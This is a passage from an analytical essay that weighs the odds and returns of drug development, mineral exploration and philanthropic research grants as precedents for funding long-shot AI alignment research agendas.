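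Approval is also a generous measure of commercial success. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011, and only 49% ever appeared among the top 3,000 in a sales ranking. Even by that modest standard, a programme is about half as likely to succeed commercially as it is to win approval. Some of the other drugs treat rare diseases and may matter a great deal to a few patients, but their sales won't pay for many failed programmes.

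### What large drug companies can expect to earn

AbbVie had the lowest likelihood of approval of the 18 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied, at 8.1%. It also owned Humira, a drug for arthritis and other immune diseases that brought in nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023. Regulators approved Humira for a dozen uses, but the study counted only a drug's first approval. Schuhmacher and colleagues conclude that a 14.3% likelihood is "far too low" to sustain a large company's research, but the rate alone can't establish that, because it doesn't measure how much the approved drugs are worth.

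The consultancy Deloitte estimates returns directly in *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026), which covers 20 of the largest drug companies, chosen by research spending in 2020. For each company, Deloitte takes the drugs in late-stage development, most of which are in Phase III or awaiting a regulator's decision. It compares the cost of getting such drugs to market, including the cost of failures, with analysts' sales forecasts, which it reduces to allow for drugs that may still fail.

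In 2025 the average forecast internal rate of return was 7.0% a year, up from 5.9% in 2024. The median was 4.0%, and at least three quarters of the companies were below the average. A few companies with new GLP-1 drugs, which treat obesity and diabetes, account for most of the difference. Without those drugs and closely related ones, the average return falls to 2.9%.

These returns look poor beside the industry's cost of capital, the return that investors could expect elsewhere for similar risk. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen put it at 10.5% a year after inflation in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (2016), a widely used estimate of drug development costs. Over ten years, a dollar grows to $1.97 at 7% a year and to $2.71 at 10.5%. The right rate for 2025 may well be lower than 10.5%, but it would have to be a lot lower for the median company's return to exceed it.

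Deloitte's 7.0% is a forecast return on drugs that mostly aren't on sale yet, and such forecasts can change quickly. Obesity drugs made up 1% of the projected value of late-stage pipelines in 2022 and about 25% in 2025. A safety problem or a price war could reverse much of that increase. Deloitte's average has been between 1.2% and 7.2% every year since 2013, so the 2025 figure is close to the highest in the series.

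The returns are modest partly because drugs are expensive to develop. Deloitte puts the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. Other methods give higher totals, such as the $6.1 billion in research spending per new drug that Schuhmacher and colleagues cite. Filipova and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 75% of research and development spending goes on drugs that fail.

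Against these costs, Deloitte forecasts that the average drug will bring in $598 million in its best year. A drug would need about four and a half such years to bring in $2.67 billion, without counting the cost of making and marketing it. Excluding GLP-1 drugs, average peak sales are $353 million, and it would take more than seven and a half years.

As in venture capital, a few winners account for most of the payoff. Deloitte expects about 9% of late-stage programmes to bring in about 70% of peak sales, after adjusting for the risk of failure. On those figures, the average programme in that 9% should sell more than 20 times as much as the average programme outside it. About 53% of late-stage programmes have forecast peak sales below $250 million. Payoffs therefore remain very unequal even among late-stage programmes, which have already passed most of the tests described above.

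The returns Deloitte calculated don't describe the whole industry. The companies in its study obtained 61% of their late-stage drugs from outside, often from smaller firms. The purchase price is a cost to the buyer but a gain to the seller, so an early investor in a biotechnology firm could do much better or much worse than 7%. The calculation also leaves out the public money that pays for some of the underlying science.

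### Whether AI is changing the odds

These odds would be out of date if AI could pick better drug candidates. The best evidence so far comes from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I over the latest three-year period, well above the rate for similar companies' other programmes. In Phase II, the AI-enabled programmes did no better than the others, and too few had finished Phase III for a comparison.

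Roland argues that the Phase II result is encouraging. If AI were only pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should fail in Phase II, and that hasn't happened. As a rough estimate, replacing Chancellor's Phase I rate with 75% and leaving the other rates unchanged would raise the likelihood of approval from 6.7% to 10.6%. That gain would only return the industry to about where it was in 2014.

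*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, describes the same pattern in an earlier group of AI-discovered molecules. Nearly 90% passed Phase I and about 40% passed Phase II, the latter close to the historical average. The review cites critics who say that most AI-derived programmes deal with familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely, which could explain the high Phase I pass rate. Roland's account is consistent with this, since the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule for a target that researchers already knew. AI may be helping companies make safer molecules without helping them work out which targets matter in a disease, which is what Phase II tests.

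IQVIA's sample is also small because it includes only programmes in which analysts could verify the use of AI. Success rates across the industry did not change from the previous year. Deloitte likewise finds that the promised savings in time and cost have not yet appeared on a large scale.

### The most expensive stage is close to an even bet

Drug companies accept odds of about one in 15 when they start human trials, but they don't commit the full cost of development at those odds. Of every 15 programmes that enter human trials, about eight end in Phase I and five in Phase II. Only two reach Phase III, where the trials are largest and failures cost the most, and about one of those two wins approval.

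The drug industry is therefore a precedent for funding a long shot's first tests, then adding money if the results are good. It is a much weaker precedent for funding an entire research agenda up front with a 5% or 10% chance of success.

The industry also runs many programmes. The average company in Schuhmacher and colleagues' sample tested 116 drugs over 17 years and won 15 approvals. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026) reports 22,940 drugs in development worldwide. Financiers have proposed pooling many projects in a single fund, and *The Health of Nations Fund* simulates one with $12.5 billion. A small biotechnology firm with one programme can't spread its risk this way, although its investors can by holding shares in other firms.

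Christiano's 10% estimate for ARC's most ambitious goals is better compared with success rates for drug projects still in the laboratory than with the 6.7% for drugs entering Phase I. Those drugs have known structures and have already passed their laboratory and animal tests, whereas ARC has yet to work out some of the ingredients of its plan. The two estimates that begin before human trials are about 4% and 0.2%, so by this comparison Christiano's 10% is rather optimistic.

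## Mineral exploration: very few prospects become mines

Mineral explorers start with odds about as long as those of a drug project still in the laboratory. A prospect is a place where the geology suggests there may be ore, which is rock with enough metal to mine at a profit. Most prospects turn out to have none. An analyst has estimated what the whole industry spent over two decades and what its discoveries were worth, which gives a fairly direct test of whether the spending was worthwhile.

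### From the first survey to the decision to build

An explorer gets a licence to search an area and starts with the cheapest work. According to Minerals Development Victoria's *Minerals exploration in Victoria*, an Australian state government guide, this usually means surveying from aircraft, mapping the ground and testing rock, water and soil. Termite mounds can contain traces of gold, and eucalyptus trees absorb metals through their roots.

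The results narrow the search to a few small targets, which the explorer drills. The first holes show what kinds of rock lie below and whether they contain minerals. If they do, the explorer drills deeper, and geologists use the samples to estimate the amount and concentration of metal. Engineers then carry out prefeasibility and feasibility studies to work out whether a mine would make money, given metal prices and the costs of construction and transport. If the studies are favourable and the government gives planning approval, the company can decide to build.

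Governments pay for some of the earliest work. In Australia, the national geological survey assesses the country's mineral potential, and federal, state and territory programmes support explorers, according to Geoscience Australia's *Australian Mineral Exploration Review*. Most later spending comes from large miners (majors), which can use the profits from their existing mines, and small exploration companies (juniors), which usually have no mine and raise money by selling shares.

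Little of this money now goes into looking for new deposits. S&P Global's *World Exploration Trends 2026* (2026) puts the industry's exploration budget for 2025 at $12.4 billion. Companies allocated 45% of it to work at and around existing mines, 34% to known deposits, and a record low of 21% to "grassroots" searches for new ones. Majors put only 19% of their budgets into grassroots work, while the average junior spent $400,000 on early-stage exploration, down from $1 million in 2012.

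Junior companies nevertheless make most of the discoveries. Richard Schodde's *Mineral Deposit Exploration* (MinEx Consulting, 2025) reports that their share of discoveries in the Western world rose from 10% in 1980 to 77% in 2023. So the companies least able to pay for a long run of failures find most of the deposits.

### The odds at each stage

Minerals Development Victoria presents the odds as a funnel that starts with 500 to 1,000 early prospects and ends with one mine. The last two columns of the table follow from the funnel's numbers.

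| Stage | Number | Share that reach the next stage | Chance of becoming a mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prospects | 500–1,000 | 10–20% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Targets for advanced exploration | 100 | 10% | 1% |
| Development projects | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Producing mine | 1 | – | – |

Minerals Development Victoria attributes its figures for how few prospects become mines to the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, but doesn't name a study. The ratios are so round that they look more like a rule of thumb than a count.

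*Risk and Uncertainty in Mineral Exploration* (Kreuzer and Etheridge, 2010), a review in the newsletter *AIG News*, collects more specific success rates and gives the source of each. It distinguishes brownfield exploration, near known deposits, from greenfield exploration, in new areas.

| Where explorers searched | Type of evidence | Targets or projects that became mines |
|---|---|---|
| Brownfield, one rich gold district | Published study | 1 in 24 |
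| Brownfield | Unpublished figures from two experts | 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 |
| Greenfield, one very successful campaign | Published study | 1 in 5.5 |
| Greenfield | Unpublished figure from Schodde | 1 in 200 |
| Greenfield, world-class deposits only | Mining companies' websites | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,333 |
| All projects of 179 Australian juniors | Published count | 1 in 97 |

Only three of these figures come from published studies, and two of those cover a single district each. In the broadest study, Kreuzer and two colleagues counted 970 projects controlled by companies that had listed on the Australian stock exchange between July 2001 and June 2006. Ten of the projects had reached the mining stage. Six years is a short period for such a count, because a deposit takes 16 years on average to go from discovery to production, according to S&P Global. Some of the other 960 may have become mines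 later. But each project had already attracted a company and its shareholders, so the count probably leaves out prospects that were dropped earlier.

These figures are not very firm, but they agree on the order of magnitude. The chance that exploration in a new area leads to a mine, measured from the first stage, is well below 1%: 0.1–0.2% in the funnel, 0.5% by Schodde's figure, and 0.03–0.1% for companies that want only world-class deposits. Apart from the one exceptional campaign, success rates of a few per cent come from searches near known deposits. A 5% success rate applies to this brownfield work or to projects well past their first tests, not to mineral exploration in general.

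Kreuzer and Etheridge cite Schodde's rule of thumb that it takes about 20,000 drill holes to make one greenfield discovery with at least $1 billion of metal in the ground. Companies reported drilling 56,015 holes in 2025. By that rule, even if every hole had been in a new area, they would be enough for fewer than three such discoveries.

As with drugs, the success rate depends on what counts as one bet. In the same issue of AIG News, Andrew Waltho of the Australian Institute of Geoscientists said that the company that makes a major discovery is typically the third, fourth or later to hold the ground. Counting each company's attempt separately gives several failures and one success, while counting the prospect as a single bet gives only the success. The earlier holders may have contributed to the discovery, because Australian states give later explorers access to the results of past work.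 An alignment agenda that fails but shows other researchers where to look next could be valuable in the same way.

Geologists can also estimate the chance that a single prospect contains a deposit. Kreuzer and Etheridge describe a method that multiplies the probabilities of four processes, all of which are necessary: rock somewhere below released metal, fluid or molten rock carried it upwards, a trap concentrated the flow, and the metal settled out there. The same arithmetic applies to a research plan that needs four ingredients, like ARC's. It also has the same weakness, because the individual probabilities are subjective, as Kreuzer and Etheridge acknowledge.

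### What the world spent and what it found

Exploration can still pay despite low odds if the few successful prospects are valuable enough. Schodde (2023), in *Exploration*, compared the world's spending on exploration with the estimated value of the deposits it found. From 2012 to 2021, explorers spent about $196 billion and found deposits worth about $135 billion, in 2023 dollars, or 69 cents of value for each dollar spent. In the previous decade they spent $173 billion and found deposits worth $222 billion, or $1.29 per dollar.

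Spending rose by 14% between the two decades, but discoveries fell from 1,504 to 840. The number of large, profitable deposits fell by a larger proportion, from 147 to 66.

Schodde sorted the deposits into tiers and gave every deposit in a tier the same value, in 2013 dollars. A Tier 1 deposit, which he calls "company making", can support a mine for more than 20 years at costs in the lowest quarter of the industry, producing over 200,000 tonnes of copper or 250,000 ounces of gold a year. Tier 2 deposits are significant but not quite as large, long-lived or profitable, and Tier 3 deposits are marginal. The rest are small or worth very little. The totals below are his values multiplied by his counts of reported deposits.

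| Tier | Value of each deposit | Deposits found, 2012–21 | Total value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | $2 billion | 19 | $38.0 billion | 45% |
| Tier 2 | $500 million | 47 | $23.5 billion | 28% |
| Tier 3 | $80 million | 245 | $19.6 billion | 23% |
| Unclassified | $10 million | 426 | $4.3 billion | 5% |

These 737 deposits come to about $85 billion. Schodde reached $135 billion by adding an estimated 103 deposits that companies had found but not yet reported, and by converting the total to 2023 dollars.

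The 19 Tier 1 deposits make up just under 3% of the discoveries but hold about 45% of the value, because Schodde counts each as equal to 25 Tier 3 deposits or 200 unclassified ones. Venture capital shows a similar pattern. However, the 45% depends on four round numbers that Schodde chose, and he labels the values "indicative / approximate-only".

### How much depends on the assumptions

The total value would have to be 45% higher for the decade to break even. Doubling the value of a Tier 1 deposit to $4 billion, with everything else unchanged, would raise the total by almost exactly that much. Luck in the number of large finds is a less likely explanation for the loss. If discoveries occur at random, the count of 19 could easily have been four or five higher or lower, but that would change the total by only about a tenth.

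Metal prices matter more. Schodde used the long-run prices that prevailed in January 2013, so that a boom in metal prices would not look like an improvement in exploration. But a mine's profit changes by a much larger percentage than the price of its metal. If building and running a mine costs $75 for every $100 of metal it sells, a 10% rise in the price increases the profit from $25 to $35, or by 40%. The gold price rose by 27% in 2024 and by 65% in 2025, according to S&P Global, and ended 2025 at $4,325 an ounce. At those prices, the gold deposits of 2012–21 would be worth far more, and the decade as a whole might show a profit. But that profit would come from the higher gold price, and an investor could have benefited from the same rise by buying gold instead of exploring for it.

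The account may also include spending on work whose results it leaves out, because industry totals for exploration usually cover work around existing mines, while Schodde valued only new deposits. In the MinEx Consulting talk *Brownfield exploration gives copper supply breathing time* (2026), he reported that work at existing mines and advanced projects added four times as much copper as greenfield discoveries did between 2010 and 2024. An earlier industry review by the consultancy BCG pointed out that some recent finds may also turn out to be larger than they first appeared.

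Other assumptions make the industry's returns look higher. Schodde valued every deposit, including those that may never be mined, and half of all copper projects at the prefeasibility or feasibility stage are currently stalled. He also valued deposits as of the decision to build, which can come a decade or more after the first spending. If the gap averages ten years, $1.29 back for each dollar is a return of only 2.6% a year after inflation. That is far below the 10.5% after-inflation cost of capital that DiMasi and colleagues used for drug companies. So even in the good decade, returns may not have been high enough to compensate investors for their risk.

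Schodde concludes that exploration created value on average before 2005, but Kreuzer and Etheridge cite several less favourable results from that period. An earlier study by Schodde of 109 Australian gold projects between 1985 and 2003 found a return of $1.02 for every dollar spent on exploration. Leveille and Doggett examined 65 Chilean copper projects from 1950 to 2004 and found that only 14 earned enough to cover their exploration costs, and that the group as a whole did not break even. These samples are narrower than Schodde's world totals, but they are evidence against treating the latest decade as an exception in a reliably profitable business.

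Leaving out the failures can easily make exploration look profitable. Bell (2025), in *Mining Exploration Business Valuation Simulations with Global VMS Deposits Database*, simulated returns on more than 800 known deposits of one type. Bell assumed that finding a deposit costs 1% of the average value of the metal in the ground, and that the market pays 5% of the value of the metal in each deposit. The average deposit therefore brings in five times its cost, even though nearly half lose money. Bell acknowledges that the model omits projects that never became deposits. If every search cost the same, whether or not it succeeded, and fewer than one in five found a deposit, exploration as a whole would lose money.

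### Where exploration paid

The world average hides large regional differences. The figures below are Schodde's, with spending in 2023 dollars.

| Region | Spending, 2012–21 | Tier 1 and 2 deposits found, 2012–21 | Value per dollar, 2002–11 | Value per dollar, 2012–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | $24.4 billion | 16 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| Africa | $22.5 billion | 9 | 2.33 | 1.19 |
| Canada | $25.7 billion | 12 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
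| United States | $13.4 billion | 4 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| China | $39.1 billion | 9 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Latin America | $40.2 billion | 9 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| World | $196.2 billion | 66 | 1.29 | 0.69 |

Explorers found as many large deposits in Africa as in Latin America, but spent nearly twice as much in Latin America. Eastern Europe had the highest ratio, 1.46, though it was based on only eight discoveries, one of them large. The ratio fell in all 11 regions that Schodde lists, which suggests a common cause.

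Skill or local knowledge may explain some of the differences. Excluding bulk minerals such as coal and iron ore, Australian companies found $1.63 of value per dollar spent at home and $1.56 abroad, while foreign companies in Australia found $1.02. Canadian companies found just under a dollar at home and 88 cents abroad. An explorer could have good reason to expect more than 69 cents, but a single decade of results is not enough to distinguish good judgement from a few lucky finds.

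Schodde found little sign of a recovery in his later work. In a 2025 paper, he estimates that a significant discovery costs about $200 million, compared with an average of $65 million between 1975 and 2005. MinEx Consulting attributes part of the problem to the boom that peaked in 2012. The extra money raised the cost of labour and drilling, and explorers crowded out of the best districts turned to poorer targets. Something similar could happen in alignment research if funding grew faster than the supply of good ideas and people to pursue them.

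Copper discoveries cost even more, at about $500 million each, according to MinEx Consulting's *Copper Exploration and Discoveries in Australia and the World* (2026). In this talk, Schodde said that copper exploration had gone from adding value to breaking even over the last 50 years. At that cost, a company that spends $10 million a year would make one discovery every 50 years on average.

### Gambler's ruin

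An exploration company that can fund only a few prospects will probably run out of money before it finds a mine. Slichter (1960), in *The Need of a New Philosophy of Prospecting*, a lecture to mining engineers, called this danger gambler's ruin. When the odds are low, an ordinary run of bad luck can bankrupt a player whose bets are profitable on average. If each venture has a one in ten chance of success, ten in a row will fail 35% of the time (0.9^10).

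For example, suppose a junior exploration company has $20 million. Each drilling programme costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of finding a deposit that the company can sell for $60 million. A programme therefore returns $3 million on average (0.05 × $60 million), for a profit of $1 million. But the company can afford only ten programmes without a success. Despite the positive expected profit, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that all ten fail and the company runs out of money.

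Slichter recommended joint ventures, as did *Examining risk in mineral exploration* (Singer and Kouda, 1999). If the junior in the example took a one-fifth share in 50 programmes, it would still spend $20 million and have an expected profit of $10 million, but the chance that every programme fails would drop to about 8%, assuming the results are independent.

Kreuzer and Etheridge say that explorers need to test between 200 and more than 3,000 greenfield targets, on average, to find a profitable mine. An explorer who tests 200 targets, each with a 1 in 200 chance of success, still has a 37% chance of finding no profitable mine. Reducing that risk to 10% takes about 460 targets.

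The odds of success in an unexplored region are hard to estimate. Allais (1957), in *Method of Appraising Economic Prospects of Mining Exploration over Large Territories*, tried to estimate them for the Algerian Sahara. Harris (1968), in *Operations Research and Regional Mineral Exploration*, explains that Allais divided the desert into squares 10 kilometres across and used the record of well-explored regions, such as the western United States, to estimate how many mining districts each square would contain. This gave him a base rate, but his forecast relied on the Sahara being geologically similar to places where people had already found ore. Allais added that the best amount to spend depends on the investor's attitude to risk as well as on the odds.

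Even an explorer with enough money may give up too soon. Slichter expected almost any management to come under great pressure to stop during a long losing streak. Dan Wood, who led the team that found the Cadia copper and gold deposits in Australia, told BCG that he used to warn his board that failure was the only thing he could guarantee, but that "You only need to be right that one time." Sometimes one success is enough. The discovery of Escondida in Chile, now the world's largest copper-producing mine, cost $3 million. But BCG interviewed six of the most successful explorers in the world, so its sample excludes those who never had such a success.

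Money and patience help only if the bets are worth more on average than they cost. An explorer who gets 69 cents of value per dollar becomes more certain of a loss with each additional bet. An alignment funder also faces both the risk of a long run of failures and the question of whether the bets are worth making. Ten independent agendas, each with Christiano's 10% chance of success, would all fail 35% of the time, the same as Slichter's ten ventures. Whether more of them are worth funding depends on the value of a success.

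### An industry that accepts long odds without clearly profiting from them

Mineral exploration is strong evidence for the first step of the argument from precedent, because companies and their shareholders have for decades knowingly paid to explore prospects with well under a 1% chance of becoming a mine. It is much weaker evidence for the second step, that they are rational to do so. By Schodde's figures, explorers as a group lost 31 cents of every dollar they spent between 2012 and 2021, though different assumptions could turn that into a profit or a larger loss.

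The better results in Australia or in the decade before 2012 would support funding long-shot research only if there were reason to think that an alignment funder resembles the explorers who did well. Alignment funders have nothing comparable to the long record of discoveries that guided Australian explorers to promising ground.

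## Research grants that no market rewards

Backers of a successful drug or mine make money that they can put into the next attempt, but a foundation that funds successful research usually gets no money back. Stuart Buck, then a vice president at the funder Arnold Ventures, argues in Inside Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Could Embrace More High-Risk, High-Reward Projects* that this makes donors timid. One big success more than repays a venture capitalist for nine losses, but it brings a philanthropist only reputation and satisfaction, which nine embarrassing failures can outweigh.

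Most funders of alignment research are in the same position as philanthropists, so past research grants are a closer precedent than start-ups or mines. Karnofsky's best-known examples are the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. He presented both as major risks that the funders took with no clear reason to expect success.

### The Rockefeller Foundation's crop research

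In the early 1940s, disease was destroying half of Mexico's wheat harvest. According to *Green Revolution*, an account by the donor association Philanthropy Roundtable, the Rockefeller Foundation spent $20,000 on a survey of Mexican agriculture in 1943 and $192,800 on a research laboratory the next year. The association's *Averting Millions of Deaths by Starvation* puts the foundation's total spending at $600 million over 50 years. The foundation spent less than 0.05% of that in the first two years, before adjusting for inflation. It risked little at the start and added money as results came in.

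It also had evidence before it began that teaching farmers better methods could raise yields. From 1906 to 1914, another Rockefeller charity had paid agents to do this on demonstration plots in the American South. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Food & Prosperity*, a history of its farm work, reports that corn yields on demonstration farms in Virginia and cotton yields on those in Georgia were both about 78% higher than on other farms. The comparison overstates the methods' effect, because the organisers tried to recruit the best farmer in each area, but the gap is large.

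In 1941, the Rockefeller Foundation sent three professors of agriculture on a two-month tour of Mexico, and they recommended a research programme. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965* describes the results. The corn breeder Edwin Wellhausen tested more than 800 Mexican varieties and raised yields at once by giving farmers the best ones from other regions. Mexico grew enough corn for itself by 1948, five years after the programme began, and enough wheat by 1956. Nobody could have known in 1943 that the work would transform farming in Asia, but the chance of producing something useful in Mexico was probably much better than one in ten.

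The foundation shares the credit with others. The Mexican government donated land and helped distribute the seed, and the decisive wheat crosses used a dwarf variety, Norin, that the programme imported from the United States. Open Philanthropy's *Seven Philanthropic Wins* also credits other governments, private companies and the Ford Foundation with turning the research into the Green Revolution, the large rise in harvests across the developing world. Estimates of the lives saved range from "hundreds of millions" in one Philanthropy Roundtable article to up to a billion in the other.

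Someone else might eventually have bred similar crops, so a fairer measure of the foundation's contribution is how much sooner they arrived. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimated that a ten-year delay would have cost the developing world $83 trillion in lost output by 2010. If the loss is proportional to the delay, bringing the Green Revolution forward by just one month would have been worth about $700 billion, more than 1,000 times the foundation's $600 million. This ignores inflation and what everyone else spent, but the margin is wide enough that the foundation's spending almost certainly paid off.

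### Katharine McCormick and the contraceptive pill

McCormick, an heiress with a scientific education, met the biologist Gregory Pincus through the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger in June 1953 and wrote him a cheque for $40,000. She then gave $150,000 to $180,000 a year, and eventually more than $2 million in total, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Spawning Birth Control*. PBS, the American broadcaster, reports that Sanger first urged McCormick to spread her money among several universities, but McCormick wanted quick results and had little confidence in academic research.

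Pincus looked like a poor bet. Harvard had dismissed him, and his small Massachusetts laboratory was struggling to pay its staff, according to PBS's *Gregory Pincus (1903-1967)*. The scientific idea was much less speculative. According to Scientific American, the hormone progesterone naturally prevents ovulation during pregnancy, and in 1951 Carl Djerassi, a chemist at the drug company Syntex, had made a similar hormone that women could take by mouth. Pincus still had to show that such a drug would work as a contraceptive. Clinical trials began in Puerto Rico in 1956, and US regulators approved the first pill in 1960, only seven years after McCormick's first cheque.

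The drug company G. D. Searle made that pill, Enovid, and *Combined Oral Contraceptives and the Risk of Thrombosis* identifies one of its two hormones as norethynodrel. A Searle chemist had made norethynodrel, and chemists at Syntex and Schering had made related hormones, according to *Antiandrogenic and antimineralocorticoid health benefits of COC containing newer progestogens*. McCormick therefore did not pay for every discovery behind the pill, and since several suitable hormones were available, another team might well have developed a pill later. Her strongest claim to credit is that she paid for the step others avoided. The medical establishment largely shunned contraceptive research at the time, so without her the wait could have been long.

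In both cases, the funder took a real risk, but on an idea with some evidence behind it. These are better precedents for an alignment agenda whose early results look promising than for one that still lacks something essential.

### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

Coefficient Giving repeats both examples, adds the polio vaccine, and argues that a portfolio with just one such success and many failures would probably still have a high impact per dollar. That is true, but a funder deciding whether to adopt the strategy also needs to know how many portfolios have no such success.

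Open Philanthropy named seven rooms in its San Francisco office after philanthropic successes. Those seven alone are not enough to calculate a success rate, which would be 10% if they came from 70 equally risky projects but 0.1% if they came from 7,000. One of the seven, the treatment of children for parasitic worms, is not a settled success, because Open Philanthropy calls its long-term benefits uncertain.

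Failures are harder to find because fewer people write about them. The Rockefeller Foundation's own history describes one. In the 1920s, a sister charity agreed to lend up to $100,000 to Fairway Farms, a Montana project that bought run-down farms and helped tenants work towards owning them. Capital arrived irregularly, bad weather disrupted planting, and farm prices collapsed. By 1932, the foundation could not have recovered its money even by selling the farms. Nobody includes the project in lists of great philanthropic bets, though it did produce some useful findings about farm size and machinery.

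When the potential payoff is very large, not knowing the probability of success matters less, up to a point. A bet that would return 1,000 times its cost needs only a 0.1% chance of success to break even. The Green Revolution may have returned even more, but it is among the most successful projects in the history of philanthropy, and a typical foundation may never fund anything like it.

Peter Wildeford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016) proposed a way to test hits-based giving. Wildeford, who then published as Peter Hurford, found the approach plausible but worried that its reputation rested on survivorship bias, the error of studying only the winners. A funder who chose badly would in effect be giving at random. He suggested adding up the benefits of the biggest hits from the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000, then dividing by everything those foundations had spent.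 He would be largely convinced if the result was about as good as giving cash to poor people through GiveDirectly.

He offered $1,500 for an answer, later raised to $2,000. Once a volunteer had taken on the project, he and a colleague drew up a more detailed plan to compare 40 grants from ten organisations, half of which took more risks and half of which relied more on proven methods. The judges would rank the grants without knowing who had made them. The plan covered only each organisation's largest grants, so it could not have produced an overall success rate, but it would have compared the two approaches. By August 2017, Wildeford had concluded that the project was not feasible in its existing form. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and those that existed usually began after 2000.

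### What Open Philanthropy has published about its own grants

Open Philanthropy could have avoided this problem by reviewing its grants as they ended. Davis (2018), writing for the organisation, explained that staff at first assumed they would publish an in-depth review of each grant. As the first grants finished, they switched to less formal check-ins, partly because they thought a hits-based approach limited the benefits of holding grantees to account in the usual way.

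When staff investigate a grant, they often estimate the chance that the recipient will reach a particular milestone. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) compared those estimates with what happened. This is a useful practice, and most venture capitalists publish nothing like it. But a recipient can reach every milestone and do no good, so accurate forecasts don't show that the grants were worth making.

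According to a comment under *GiveWell's top charities are increasingly hard to beat*, Open Philanthropy estimated that fewer of its grants to help people in the near term had matched or beaten GiveWell's recommended charities than expected. GiveWell looks for giving opportunities with strong evidence. The estimates excluded grants for farm animals and for the long-term future, the category that includes AI safety.

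The farm animal grants have a better record. Wildeford calculated that campaigns to get hens out of cages made up 12.5% of Open Philanthropy's early grants, excluding those to GiveWell's top charities. He thought they might count as a hit if companies kept their pledges. Open Philanthropy reports that by 2024 companies had fulfilled 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2023. The campaigns did not take decades to produce a result, and anyone can check whether a company has stopped buying eggs from caged hens.

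In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger admits that he struggled for years to describe the organisation's track record clearly. He lists its biggest wins, including more than 100,000 lives saved, but health programmes that already had good evidence behind them saved those lives, so they do little to support the case for long shots. Coefficient Giving also names some disappointments. Its work on genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria has not yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic preparedness funding that its grantees sought never materialised. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a count of hits and misses across all its grants.

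GiveWell did a fuller review of a grant for dispensers that let people add chlorine to their drinking water. It found about a third as many users as it had estimated and decided not to renew the funding. Basic research is harder to check this way, but Coefficient Giving could still sort its finished research grants into rough grades of success and publish how many fell into each.

### Scientists with longer and more forgiving funding

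The best evidence with a comparison group comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, supports people instead of particular projects. It gives its investigators years before a review, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. Most of their peers rely on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more fixed goals, and are hard to renew after a failure.

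*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had similarly strong records, mainly winners of early-career prizes. HHMI picks scientists who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would credit the funding with the effects of their talent. To reduce this problem, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners whose careers most resembled those of HHMI investigators, then compared how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments.

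The HHMI investigators published about 40% more papers than the prize winners and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also produced about a third more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work, adjusted for age. If HHMI had merely picked better scientists, its investigators should have had fewer flops, so the extra flops suggest that they were taking more risks.

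The downside of those risks looks small. The investigators published more flops, but also more papers overall, so flops made up about the same share of their papers as before, while top papers made up a larger share. However, these figures leave out failures that never led to a paper, and risky research probably produces more of those.

The effect of tolerating failure is also hard to separate from the effects of the generous budgets, prestige and freedom that HHMI investigators receive. The weighting can't adjust for promise that HHMI's reviewers saw but the scientists' records didn't show. The results are good evidence for giving proven scientists time and freedom, but weaker evidence for backing an unproven idea with a 5% chance of success. Coefficient Giving says it looks for people with strong track records even when their approach is unproven, which makes its grants somewhat more like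 HHMI's.

### Returns on publicly funded crop research

Another way to judge research without a market is to add up its benefits across many projects. Alston, Pardey and Rao did this for CGIAR in *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (2022). CGIAR, founded in 1971, is an international network of agricultural research centres, one of which grew out of the Rockefeller programme in Mexico. The three researchers collected every known study of the returns on CGIAR's research or on public agricultural research in developing countries, and converted the results to a common ratio of benefits to costs.

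*Rekindling the Slow Magic of Agricultural R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports a median estimate of about $10 of benefits for each dollar spent, for both CGIAR and the national programmes. The estimates discount the benefits because they arrive over decades. A group that campaigns for more agricultural research commissioned the original report, according to *The Magic of CGIAR Research* (2020), a summary of its findings. Economists may also prefer to study programmes that are known to have worked, which would push the median up. Even so, the research would still break even if the typical estimate were ten times too high.

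This is stronger evidence than the Green Revolution alone, because it covers hundreds of estimates instead of one famous success. But much of CGIAR's work improves crops step by step, and it did not choose its projects for being long shots. Its returns are therefore better evidence for patient public research than for bets that will probably fail.

### Which outcomes the evidence covers

The evidence for failure-tolerant funding is strongest where someone can count the results. HHMI's investigators wrote more highly cited papers, and companies kept most of their pledges on hen welfare. Citations measure influence on other scientists, not benefit to the public, but they do allow a comparison between funders.

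Coefficient Giving's record in AI safety is mostly in building the field. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first group to about 100 at a time, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This early, speculative grant was a success, and it shows that such funding can create a profession. But we can't estimate from MATS's growth or the history of research grants how often the profession's research will succeed in making advanced AI safer.

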